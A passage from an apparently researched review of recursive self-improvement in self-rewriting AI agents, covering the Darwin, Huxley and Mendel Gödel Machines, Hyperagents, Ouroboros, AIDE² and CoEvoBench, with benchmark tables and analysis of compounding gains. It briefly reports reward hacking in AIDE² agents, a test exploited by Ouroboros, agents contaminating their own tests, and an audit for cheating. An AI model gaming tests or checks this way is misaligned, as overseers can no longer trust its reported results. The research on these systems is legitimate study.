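and the chance of selection is *w* divided by the sum of all the weights. A version that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker version. The best agent in the SWE-bench run had two ancestors that scored below their own parents, and a system that always built on its top scorer would probably have abandoned them.

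Step 2 is only partly self-diagnosis, because a separate model reads the agent's logs, using a fixed prompt that people wrote. The prompt includes the hidden tests that the agent failed. Answers could leak from these tests into the agent's code, so Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes by hand and found no sign of leakage.

The agent could rewrite its own harness, but not the weights, the benchmark, the diagnosis step or the archive's rules.

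### What the DGM gained

After 80 rounds, the score on the SWE-bench Verified subset had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%, though its tasks all came from just three Python projects. On Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The Polyglot result is more reliable because Zhang and colleagues tested the first and best agents on the full benchmark. Scores on the tasks used to select agents are usually somewhat inflated. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, about seven points higher than the best agent's score on the full benchmark.

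These scores are dated. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the self-edits and attempted the SWE-bench tasks. o1, which diagnosed the failures, is also from 2024, and o3-mini, which attempted the Polyglot tasks, came out in January 2025. It is more useful to compare the DGM with a human-built harness from the same period, such as OpenHands, an open-source agent that solved 51.0% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with the same Claude model. The DGM roughly matched what engineers had made public, but it was still behind the best commercial agents.

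One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and $22,000. Most of the money probably went on testing. Testing one version on 60 tasks cost around $350, and about 41 of the 80 children could still edit code and so were tested on all 60. That comes to more than $14,000 before the 200-task tests.

The best agent's changes were sensible and rather ordinary. Besides the better file editor, it gained a check that restarted the task if the agent had produced no change or had changed only test files, with a limit of three attempts. It was also changed to produce several solutions and have a model choose among them.

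Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. In one variant, the original agent wrote every change, so the agent making the changes never improved. Another had no archive and always changed the latest working version. A third kept the archive but always chose the top-scoring version to change.

| System | SWE-bench Verified subset | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
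| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always changes the top scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed improver | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered most. Without it, the system gained only three points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot, because one bad edit spoiled everything after it. When the archive was kept but the improver stayed the same, the system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24. So more than half of the improvement didn't require the improver to change.

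The rest of the gap is substantial. Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a result of 28.0% is hard to dismiss as bad luck. About half of the full system's children could still edit code, against a third with the fixed improver. However, for the same number of rounds, a full run cost more than twice as much as either the fixed-improver run or the run without an archive, which cost about $10,000 each.

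The transfer tests ask whether the new harness is any good away from the model and tasks that shaped it.

| Harness evolved on | Tested on | Model in the test | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |
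| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues take all of this as evidence that the improvements are general, which is fair for the harness that evolved on SWE-bench. It did even better with a newer Claude model than with the one it evolved with, and on Polyglot, which played no part in its evolution, it nearly matched the agent that evolved there. The evidence is weaker for the harness that evolved on Polyglot. With either Claude model, it gained only about one point on that benchmark, or roughly three exercises out of 225, which is well within the noise. Much of its improvement was probably specific to o3-mini.

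### The Mendel Gödel Machine

By August 2026, the starting score was much higher. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) began with a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which solved 68.3% of the same 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the DGM used, with a harness that hadn't yet evolved.

Their system builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the DGM that chooses which version to change by looking at how well its descendants have done. Both earlier systems base each edit on the log of one failed task. Liu and colleagues noticed that the archive holds a great many other logs, and that comparing two of them might reveal more than studying one. They added two kinds of edit:

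- The agent can compare its own attempts at two different tasks and look for a weakness that shows up in both.
- It can also compare its failed attempt with another agent's attempt at the same task. It doesn't copy the other agent's code, but tries to work out what that agent did differently and build the same habit into its own harness.

As a made-up example, suppose a failed task depends on ten parts of the harness, one of which is faulty. An editor that picks a part at random has a 10% chance of finding the fault. If a second failure has the same cause but shares only four of those parts, the chance rises to 25%. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this and simulate it, but in both cases they assume that the comparisons are informative. When they set that advantage to zero in the simulation, the new system did no better than the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

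In the real experiments, each system had a budget of 200 task attempts and made 24 self-edits. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Mendel system's score rose from 68.3% to 78.3%, compared with 73.3% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. On 60 Polyglot tasks, Mendel's score rose from 50.8% to 93.2%, compared with 77.9% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The SWE-bench gap is only three tasks, so it could easily be chance, but the 15.3-point gap on Polyglot is much stronger evidence of a difference between the two systems.

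The harness that evolved on Polyglot also raised scores on two benchmarks that weren't used to evolve it. The score rose from 16.7% to 26.7% on SWE-bench Pro, which has harder tasks, and from 41.7% to 55.0% on a version of SWE-bench with several programming languages. The harness that evolved on SWE-bench raised the score of a different company's model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from 45.0% to 75.0%. This suggests that a loop could evolve a harness cheaply on a small model for use with a larger one.

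The ablations are harder to trust. Without the comparisons between tasks, the system reached 79.7% on Polyglot, and without the comparisons between agents it reached 74.6%. But the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which has neither, had reached 77.9%. Taken at face value, adding only the comparisons between tasks was worse than adding neither. More likely, results vary by several points from run to run, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could run only a few repeats.

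### Ouroboros

The systems described so far improve during an experiment and then stop. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites itself while people are using it and doesn't need a benchmark score to accept a change. The agent proposes an edit to its own repository, automatic checks run, and a panel of language models reviews the exact text of the edit. If the text changes during the review, the system cancels the edit. An accepted edit becomes part of the program that handles later work.

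Some edits come from sessions in which the agent's only task is to improve itself, and finishing one session can schedule the next. Others start when ordinary work goes wrong. The longest public deployment, an agent called Hope, had been running for 161 days by 6 August 2026 and had dealt with about 3,600 people. Some of them noticed that it occasionally sent the same message twice, and Hope traced the fault and added a check for duplicates. Hope's reviews of its own code also kept failing because the material was too long for the model to read at once, so it wrote a new method for selecting the most important files.

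Over that period, Hope's repository accepted 1,085 self-modifications, about 94% of them written by the agent. Running the agent cost $110,600 in model fees. The reviewers had recently been blocking 63.5% of attempts, though Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that language models reviewing another language model may share its blind spots.

The agent doesn't control the emergency stop, which its supervising program handles, and it can't raise its own spending limit through its ordinary tools. The weights are frozen here too, but the agent can switch to a different model, which could change its abilities far more than any edit to the harness. *Dalek* (Xie, 2026) proposes a design in which an agent can also rewrite the runtime that executes it and pass the new runtime on to its copies.

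With Claude Opus 5, Ouroboros succeeded in 86.7% of attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult command-line tasks, after the researchers removed one success that had exploited a weak test. The best competing result was 83.8%, but that competitor used a different model, so the harness may not explain the difference. When both sides used the same model, Ouroboros effectively tied with OpenAI's Codex on SWE-bench Pro (58.2% against 59.4%) and with Anthropic's Claude Code on GAIA, a test of general assistants (78.2% against 78.8%). It won clearly on CL-Bench, which measures learning across a sequence of tasks, scoring 0.230 against 0.196 for the same model with only its past interactions in the prompt.

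None of these figures measures self-improvement, because the researchers froze the harness for the benchmark runs and tested a different branch of the software from the one Hope was rewriting. Measuring the effect of 161 days of self-editing would require running Hope's first and latest versions on the same tasks with the same model. Razzhigaev and colleagues report no such comparison.

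## Does the rewritten system get better at improving itself?

Comparing the first and latest versions of Hope, the Ouroboros agent, would show whether it had become a better assistant, but not whether it had become better at editing itself, which recursive self-improvement (RSI) in the middle sense requires. The builders of the early self-rewriting agents mostly didn't measure that ability separately and assumed it would rise with the benchmark score.

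### Coding skill and self-editing skill

The assumption in *Darwin Gödel Machine* is that self-improvement "is fundamentally a coding task".

For a coding agent, this is reasonable. A SWE-bench task and a round of self-editing both start with a Python repository and a description of what should change, so a habit such as running the tests before finishing helps with both.

But improving a program takes more than carrying out a change. It also requires working out why the agent failed and thinking of a change worth making. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a separate model with a fixed prompt did both, so the agent could only get better at carrying out the changes it was given. This may be one reason the DGM kept more than half of its gain even with a fixed improver.

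Outside coding, there is little to support the assumption that a system that gets better at its task also gets better at improving itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes poetry. Its poems could go from bad to publishable without the agent getting any better at finding bugs in the Python code that runs it. The loop would then keep the versions with higher-scoring poems, but they would be no better at editing their own code than the first version was.

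### How to test an improver

A rising score can't show whether the system is getting better at improving itself, because the improver and the program it works on change together. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, illustrate this with two programs that both score zero. Any improver raises the first program's score by 0.1 and the second's by 0.8. If an early improver works on the first and a later improver works on the second, the later one looks eight times as good, though the two are equally skilled. An improver can also look worse while getting better, because gains can shrink as a score nears its maximum.

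Chen and colleagues recommend a swap test. The researcher gives the old and new improvers identical copies of a program and the same budget, then compares the resulting programs on held-out tasks.

Few researchers directly test whether a later improver beats an earlier one. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that described their own systems as RSI, and 26 of them claimed a better improver. Of those 26, 23 reported some related comparison, and the new method did better in 22. But only four ran an earlier and a later improver from identical starting points with equal budgets. Another seven ran the whole loop twice, once with the improver free to change and once with it frozen, as the DGM experiments did. That shows whether letting the improver change helps, but the two runs soon edit different programs, so it doesn't show that a later improver would beat an earlier one on the same program.

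### Judging an agent by its descendants

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption that an agent's coding skill is a good guide to its capacity for self-improvement. Using the family trees of agents produced by self-rewriting loops, they compared each agent's benchmark score with the best score among its descendants. If the assumption were correct, the two scores should rise together.

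An agent's score only weakly predicted how well its best descendant did. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the correlation was 0.44 for the scores that guide SICA and 0.29 for those that guide the DGM. On Polyglot, it was 0.27 for SICA and 0.38 for the DGM. Even the highest of these correlations means that an agent's score accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in its best descendant's performance. Wang and colleagues call this the "Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch". Some of the weakness probably comes from noise, since a score based on a few dozen tasks is a rough measure of coding skill.

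Their alternative is to judge an agent by its whole clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) is the score that the best member of its clade can be expected to have when the search ends:

CMP(*a*) = E[max *U*(*a*′) over all *a*′ in the final clade of *a*]

Here *U* is the share of tasks an agent solves. Nobody can calculate this during a search, because most of the clade doesn't exist yet. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates it from the family members that do exist:

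estimated CMP(*a*) = tests passed by the clade so far / tests attempted by the clade so far

Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and agent B solves 21. A's score comes from pages of instructions about a few particular repositories, and every edit to these pages breaks something else, so its two children solve only 24 and 21. B has tidy code and a good tool for reading logs, and its children solve 33 and 36. A's clade, which is A and its children, has passed 75 of 180 tests (42%), while B's has passed 90 (50%). B's clade is therefore ahead by 8 points, even though A's own score is 15 points higher than B's.

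For each agent, HGM draws a random value from a distribution centred near the clade's pass rate, and the agent with the highest draw edits itself. More tests make the distribution narrower. If A and B were the only candidates, A would be chosen about 6% of the time at first. HGM also narrows every distribution as it uses up its budget, so by the halfway point, with the same test results, A would be chosen only about 1% of the time.

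HGM also allocates its tests differently. The DGM gives every working child 60 tests, even if it starts badly. HGM runs one test at a time, mostly on the agents doing well, and creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents in the tree. With 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents, or roughly 15 tests each on average.

Wang and colleagues prove that a search with access to the exact CMP could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. Their proof assumes that finding proofs uses no resources and that only the final agent's score matters. The estimate of CMP is much cruder, but it still had a correlation with the best descendant's score of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, after they removed the agent's own tests and the branch containing that descendant. These figures give more weight to agents whose estimates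 are based on more tests. With equal weights, the advantage over SICA on SWE-bench nearly disappears (0.51 against 0.44).

All three systems then started from the same agent and had 800 tests to spend.

| | Starting agent | SICA | DGM | HGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 40.0% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Polyglot | 20.3% | 25.4% | 27.1% | 30.5% |
| Processor hours, SWE-bench | – | Repeated errors | 1,231 | 517 |
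| Processor hours, Polyglot | – | 572 | 2,385 | 347 |

HGM's lead over the DGM on SWE-bench is two tasks, which could easily be luck. It saves more in processor time, but some of that saving comes from running edits and tests in parallel, which doesn't depend on clades.

The gains did carry over to other tasks. The best agent from a longer run solved 40.1% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks that don't overlap with SWE-bench Verified, while its original ancestor solved 34.8%. SWE-agent, a leading human-built harness in September 2025, solved 39.6% with the same model, GPT-5 mini.

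HGM is good evidence that a loop shouldn't rely on benchmark scores alone to choose which agents to build on, but it doesn't establish that later agents are better improvers than earlier ones. B's descendants might do well because B is a skilled editor or because B's code is easy for any agent to build on, and either would raise B's CMP. The SWE-bench experiment also used GPT-5 to write the edits and the weaker GPT-5 mini to take the tests, so each agent was scored while running on a different model from the one it used for editing.

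### An improver that can edit itself

*Hyperagents*, which first appeared in March 2026 and was revised that November, drops the assumption that an agent good at its task is also good at editing itself. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program. The meta agent receives the location of the code, the earlier test results and the number of rounds left. It can change anything in the program, including its own instructions for making changes. The model's weights stay frozen, and in the main experiments people still set fixed rules for choosing which versions to modify and how to score them.

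This made little difference on coding. The median hyperagent run scored 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, slightly below the original DGM's 30.7%.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two tasks where coding skill should help less. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted or rejected a machine-learning paper. The other was to write the reward function (the formula a robot learns to maximise) for a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the robot had to walk forward. In the held-out test, it had to raise its torso as high as possible, which it could do best by jumping. The researchers ran each method five times, with 100 rounds per run. The table gives median test scores, with 95% intervals in brackets.

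| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM customised by hand for each task | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents with a frozen improver | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

The original DGM did badly, as expected if its progress depends on the task being coding. Full hyperagents significantly outscored both the original DGM and the version with a frozen improver. Their lead over the customised DGM was not statistically significant, so their practical benefit may be that nobody has to customise the system.

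The rise in the paper-review score from 0.0 to 0.710 is less impressive than it looks. The starting agent scored zero because its replies weren't in the format the grader required, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early improvement was learning this format. A coin flip between accept and reject would be right about half the time, so the median hyperagent ended about 0.2 above chance. That is still a real achievement, since the reviewer from AI Scientist-v2, an earlier automated-research system, scored 0.630.

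The metric improvement@k, or imp@k, measures the improver by itself. A fixed meta agent *M* produces up to *k* new task agents from an initial task agent *A* and its descendants, and the best one is selected using a validation set.

imp@*k* = test score of the best new agent − test score of *A*

If *A* scores 0.20 and the best of 50 new agents scores 0.35, then imp@50 is 0.15.

Improvers that had evolved on paper review and robotics were tested on a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The initial improver had a median imp@50 of 0.0. Agents from the customised DGM also had a median of 0.0, with an interval of 0.0 to 0.010, so what had helped them on the earlier tasks did not help here. Transferred hyperagents had an imp@50 of 0.630, with an interval of 0.540 to 0.630.

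In October 2026, Chen and colleagues objected that this experiment had moved the task agent along with the improver, so either could have been responsible for the result. The November revision of *Hyperagents* reports the effect of moving each one separately. Moving only the improver gave an imp@50 of 0.620 (0.550 to 0.660), and moving only the task agent gave 0.100 (0.0 to 0.560). The improver-only experiment is very close to a swap test, because the old and new improvers began with the same task agent and had the same 50 rounds. Its result is strong evidence for RSI in the middle sense.

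The new improvers seem to have learned fairly general habits that would be useful on a new task. They had written code to track scores across versions, and they kept notes. One note recorded that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next step was to combine them. A later note recorded that a correction had gone too far and that the agent was now accepting 94% of papers.

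But the size of the effect is hard to interpret, because here too the starting agent scored zero through a formatting failure. An improver that fixes this failure raises the score to whatever level the underlying model could already grade mathematics. Zhang and colleagues also had a transferred improver start from a working, human-built grader called ProofAutoGrader. After 200 rounds, the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark had risen from 0.561 to 0.601. This four-point gain is probably closer to what such an improver can add to a program that already works.

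The advantage also faded in longer runs where the improver could keep editing itself. After 200 rounds, hyperagents that began with the transferred improver reached 0.640 and those that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Starting with the transferred improver mainly saved time. Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

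### AIDE²

AIDE² applies the same idea to agents that do machine-learning research. It comes from Weco, which has a commercial interest in the result. According to Weco's *Overview*, its product repeatedly rewrites a customer's code to improve a metric the customer has chosen. A company profile by AI Engineer reports that Weco raised $8 million in seed funding in 2025. Weco announced AIDE² in July 2026, and *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave a full account in September.

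The system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent starts with working code and tries to improve its score on a metric within a fixed dollar budget. The outer loop rewrites the agent's harness and keeps a rewrite only if the agent's average grade rises. The tasks include training models, solving programming-contest problems and improving the harnesses of other agents. The agent sees only a public score, while the outer loop grades it on private data, so a rewrite gains nothing by exploiting quirks of the public score.

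The main run took eight days. The loop accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites and rejected the rest, some of which didn't run at all. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which its staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The loop accepted two rewrites in one further run and four in another.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested the starting agent, two evolved versions and the production agent on four benchmarks that the run had not used. Each version number is the step at which that version appeared.

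| Agent | ALE-Bench (contest algorithms) | MLE-Bench (machine learning) | WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | FML-Bench (research code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 | 0.678 | 0.262 | 15.0% |
| Version 47 | 1713 | 0.730 | 0.798 | 19.7% |
| Version 85 | 1790 | 0.722 | 0.793 | 19.9% |
| Weco's production agent | 1511 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 19.6% |

Both evolved versions clearly beat the starting agent. Against the production agent, version 85 has a large lead on ALE-Bench and a small one on MLE-Bench, and it ties on FML-Bench. The very large gap on WeatherBench 2 comes from three attempts at a single task, so its size is uncertain.

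Version 85 had a new search method that switched among five styles of solution, so it didn't keep refining one idea after progress stopped. It also no longer pasted the entire history of a run into each prompt, which made typical prompts 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark.

Reward hacking fell as well. Srikanth and colleagues asked the agents to speed up small GPU programs. They counted a case as reward hacking if a program looked faster in isolation but crashed, or lost more than half its speedup, in a real training run. The rate was 55% for the starting agent, 39% for version 47 and 32% for version 85, against 39% for the production agent. There were only 38 cases, so version 85's advantage over the production agent is about three cases. The fall from 55% is more convincing, and the loop never selected directly for less reward hacking.

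These results show that an automated loop can build a better research agent. They don't show much about whether the improver got better, because Weco's production agent wrote every rewrite in the main run and never changed. For the same reason, the process isn't RSI even in the weak sense. Srikanth and colleagues call it recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits, but that agent doesn't make the edits.

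In their "ignition test", Srikanth and colleagues put version 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the production agent in the same role. Each led three runs of 50 steps, and all six runs started with version 47 as the agent to improve. The runs led by version 47 finished with an average grade of 0.780, and those led by the production agent with 0.782. Version 47's runs got close to their final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent's, which would be a useful gain in speed if it held up. Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because each agent led only three runs.

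The test is also a fairly good check on the coding-skill assumption, or at least on its equivalent for research agents. Version 47 had beaten the production agent on all four outside benchmarks, though only barely on FML-Bench, and improving harnesses was one of the skills the loop had selected for. If being better at the tasks made an agent better at improving agents, the effect should have appeared here. Perhaps there was an effect, and three runs were too few to detect it. Version 47 may also have adapted to cheap, quick experiments, whereas an outer-loop agent waits about two hours for each result. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a blog post on the July announcement, quotes Weco as believing it is "not near an intelligence explosion with the current system".

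### Other comparisons of old and new improvers

A few other experiments have found that the updated improver works better than the original, though with smaller effects than in *Hyperagents*. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports one of the four matched swap tests that Chen and colleagues found. The original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2, starting from the same system with the same budget. The comparison is well controlled, but it covers only one system at one budget.

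*Skill∞* (2026) describes a loop that refines its own procedure for writing "skills", which are reusable instructions for an agent. Agents passed 55.9% of tests with skills from the original procedure and 60.7% with skills from the refined one. The refined procedure had a stricter standard of evidence. It accepted a fix only if the agent made progress on the failure, not merely because the new instructions mentioned it.

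*MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) compares an improver that can change with one that is frozen. Letting the improver change raised accuracy from 48.9% to 55.3% on a set of office questions and from 37.2% to 45.3% on a set of search questions. On a simulated household task, where the frozen version already scored 92.3%, it raised accuracy by only two points.

A better improver may help less when the old one was already good. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) kept the agent's model fixed and tried three different models as the improver: Claude Sonnet 4.6, the mid-range DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the small GPT-OSS-20B. All three reduced the same fault, in which the agent contaminated its own tests, though the researchers note that an improver needs enough reasoning ability to follow instructions and write working edits. Above that threshold, a stronger improver may just find the same fix. This could help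 explain why the gain from a better improver was so large in *Hyperagents*, where the original improver usually couldn't get past a formatting error, and so hard to detect in AIDE², where the old improver was the product of two years of engineering.

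## Do the gains build on one another or run out?

If weak and strong improvers often find the same fixes, the number of fixes to find may be limited. Most self-rewriting systems leave the model's weights frozen, so sceptics argue that these systems can only find the best harness for the model they already have. Someone who makes this limited-search objection can accept that the gains are real, and even that later versions are better editors, but still expect the gains to run out.

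Write *S*(*W*, *h*) for the score of a model with weights *W* in harness *h*. If *W* can't change, the best score a loop can reach is

ceiling(*W*) = max over all harnesses *h* of *S*(*W*, *h*)

Suppose an agent solves 20% of its tasks, and the best possible harness for its model would raise that to 65%. Rewriting the harness can then add at most 45 percentage points, however long the loop runs. A version twice as good at editing itself would reach 65% sooner but wouldn't get past it.

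Some evidence suggests that harness edits mainly help a model use abilities it already has. In *RSIGym* (2026), an environment where agents can change both a harness and a model's weights, the harness edits addressed recurring failures in carrying out tasks, so part of the improvement could come from using the model's existing abilities differently. But nobody knows where the ceiling is for any real model, and the objection matters much less if the ceiling is at 95% than if it is at 25%.

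### The arithmetic of compounding

Suppose the first round gains *g* points and each later round gains *r* times as much as the one before. After *n* rounds the total gain is

*g* + *gr* + *gr*² + … + *gr*ⁿ⁻¹ = *g*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*)

for any *r* other than 1. If *r* is below 1, the total approaches *g*/(1 − *r*) and never passes it. If *r* is above 1, each gain is larger than the last and growth accelerates. The table shows the totals when the first round gains 10 points, on a scale with no upper limit.

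| Each gain compared with the last | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 17.5 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 10% smaller | 27.1 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 100 |
| The same size | 30.0 | 100.0 | 200.0 | None |
| 10% larger | 33.1 | 159.4 | 572.7 | None |

After three rounds, the explosion in the last row is only six points away from the second row, which isn't an explosion. The score of an agent that solves half of a 50-task benchmark varies by about seven points from run to run through luck alone. So a short experiment can rule out gains that halve each round, but it can't distinguish gains that slowly shrink from gains that slowly grow.

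Shrinking gains don't always imply a limit, either. If round *n* gains 10/*n* points, the gains are 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on, and the total eventually passes any number. But it grows slowly, reaching about 52 points after 100 rounds and 75 after 1,000.

The time each round takes also matters. If each round gains 10% less than the last but takes 20% less time, the gain per day rises by about 12% a round. Progress would speed up but still stop at 100 points.

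### Why a percentage can't show acceleration for long

Most self-rewriting systems report the percentage of tasks they solve, which can't go above 100. An agent that starts at 50% might remove half of its failures in the first round, 60% of those left in the second, and 70% of those left in the third. Its score would rise to 75%, 90% and then 97%, so the gains would be 25, 15 and 7 points. The agent would be getting better at fixing its failures every round, but a graph of its scores would level off.

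A percentage score that starts low can accelerate for a while. A score of 2% can double five times, to 64%, before another doubling would take it past 100%. Its growth then has to slow, whatever the improver is doing, so a flattening benchmark score is weak evidence for the limited-search objection.

It would be better to count how many experiments each gain of a fixed size takes. Karpathy's autoresearch, for example, cut training time by about 11%, and training time can be halved many times before it reaches a physical limit. If the first 5% cut took 300 experiments, the next took 200 and the one after took 120, progress would be accelerating. If they took 300, 600 and 1,500, further gains would be getting harder to find. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement*, the company Prime Intellect later ran the same kind of loop for 10,000 trials and beat the human baseline, but the final result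 alone doesn't show whether later gains took more or fewer trials than earlier ones.

*Agent Plasticity* (2026) uses a cost measure of this kind, the number of score points gained per $1,000. Agents with frozen weights play chess against Stockfish, a strong chess program, and revise their own tools and notes after every 16 training games, for 20 rounds. Comparing the points gained per $1,000 in the first five rounds and the last five would be a reasonable test for acceleration, provided a point is about equally hard to gain at both ends of the scale.

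### What happens if the set of changes can grow

Bobadilla-Suarez gives the limited-search objection a mathematical form. Let *V* measure the quality of the agent's work, let *B* be the highest quality it can reach with the changes available to it, and let *η*ₜ be the average gain in round *t*. Then

*η*₁ + *η*₂ + *η*₃ + … ≤ *B* − *V*(start)

If the set of changes a system can reach stays the same, its score has a ceiling. The gains can't add up to more than the distance to that ceiling, so they must shrink towards zero. If every round gains at least some fixed amount, the score eventually passes any proposed ceiling. For example, a system that starts at 0.20 and gains 0.01 per round passes 0.65 in round 46. Returns may therefore not diminish if the set of reachable changes keeps growing.

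This is close to a tautology, and Bobadilla-Suarez says the proofs are deliberately short. The substantive claims are two assumptions about agents with frozen weights. The first is that rewriting the harness can enlarge the set of reachable changes. For instance, an agent might write and keep a script that runs a single test in isolation, and then use it to check patches it couldn't check before. The second is that the weights impose a ceiling that no harness can lift.

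If both assumptions hold, the limited-search objection is right that gains must eventually shrink, but we can infer little from it about their size before then. They can still go 1, 1, 1, 20, 1, and a distant ceiling would leave plenty of room for such a jump. However, a growing set of changes doesn't guarantee steady progress, because each new tool may make less further improvement possible than the one before.

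Bobadilla-Suarez also gave two Claude models four rounds to fix each of 55 real software issues, revising their own answers as they went. The average gain in each task's best score fell from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029 for the stronger model, and from 0.097 to 0.036 to 0.033 for the weaker one. That fits the theorem, but the gains would probably shrink even without a ceiling, because solved tasks add zeros to the average and the unsolved ones are harder. The agents were also revising patches, not their own harnesses.

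A second dataset covers 401 sessions of AI-assisted work at a software company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, the amount of changed code fell as the session went on. The same pattern appears in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools, so it may just be how people edit code.

To settle this, Bobadilla-Suarez proposes keeping the model fixed and giving it a series of harnesses, from one with no tools to one that lets the agent write and keep tools. The test is whether the model can solve tasks with the richer harnesses that it couldn't solve in many attempts with the poorer ones. Bobadilla-Suarez doesn't run the experiment in the paper.

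### CoEvoBench: a strong first step

The frozen weights may be what holds these systems back. *CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the weights can change too. It gave five leading "researcher" models the job of improving a much smaller one, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, by retraining it, rewriting its harness, or both. Each researcher had 24 hours, four graphics processors, and $100 to spend on a larger teacher model that could generate training data.

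The tasks came from five areas: repairing software, working in a terminal, operating applications, handling telecom customer service, and using tools over several turns with memory. Researchers could read the details of some tasks but got only scores on others. The final result came from a third set of tasks, which they never saw. Each researcher had three attempts in each area, for a total of 75 runs.

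For comparison, Xiao and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned version of the same small model in a good existing harness. It averaged 37.4%, while the starting system averaged 1.1%.

| Researcher | Average score | Share of the gap closed | Harness edits per run | Training jobs per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 31.2% | 83% | 28.1 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.2% | 64% | 29.9 | 2.7 |
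| GLM-5.3 | 12.2% | 31% | 21.8 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 9.4% | 23% | 24.4 | 3.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 7.9% | 19% | 10.4 | 6.9 |

GPT-6 Astra's result is impressive for a day's work, but the first candidate that a researcher submitted for scoring typically delivered about three quarters of a run's total gain. It also brought the largest single gain in 25 of the 28 improving runs that passed an audit for cheating. If the first gain is three quarters of the total and later gains shrink at a constant rate, each gain is a quarter as large as the one before.

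New bests also became rarer as runs went on. Xiao and colleagues took the runs that submitted five or more candidates and split the work after the first one into two halves. A candidate from the later half was less than half as likely to beat the previous best as one from the earlier half. In the longest run, which had 16 candidates, only two beat the previous best after some quick early gains. In both cases, Astra had revised the harness and then retrained the model to suit it.

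That run points to one reason gains may not add up, which is that improving either the model or the harness can undo an earlier improvement to the other. The training data are recordings of a model working in one harness, so the trained model learns habits that fit that harness. In one Astra run, retraining let the small model solve five more tasks than it did with its original weights. After Astra revised the harness, the same retrained weights solved four fewer tasks than the original ones. After another round of training on fresh recordings, the model again solved more tasks than the original weights, this time by four.

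The weaker researchers also responded poorly to failed experiments. On the terminal tasks, Qwen3.8-max trained a model that did no better than the original, attributed this to a lack of data, generated more and trained again. Astra abandoned training after one attempt lowered the score. The two runs ended with nearly the same test score, so the extra training had no clear benefit.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that current models can make a strong first improvement but can't yet use feedback from the improved system to make another. This describes the runs fairly, but the setup favours a big first step. The small model started near zero, partly because it couldn't follow the required format for its actions, and fixing a problem like that lets a model use much more of its ability at once. The first candidate could also contain hours of work and many separate edits.

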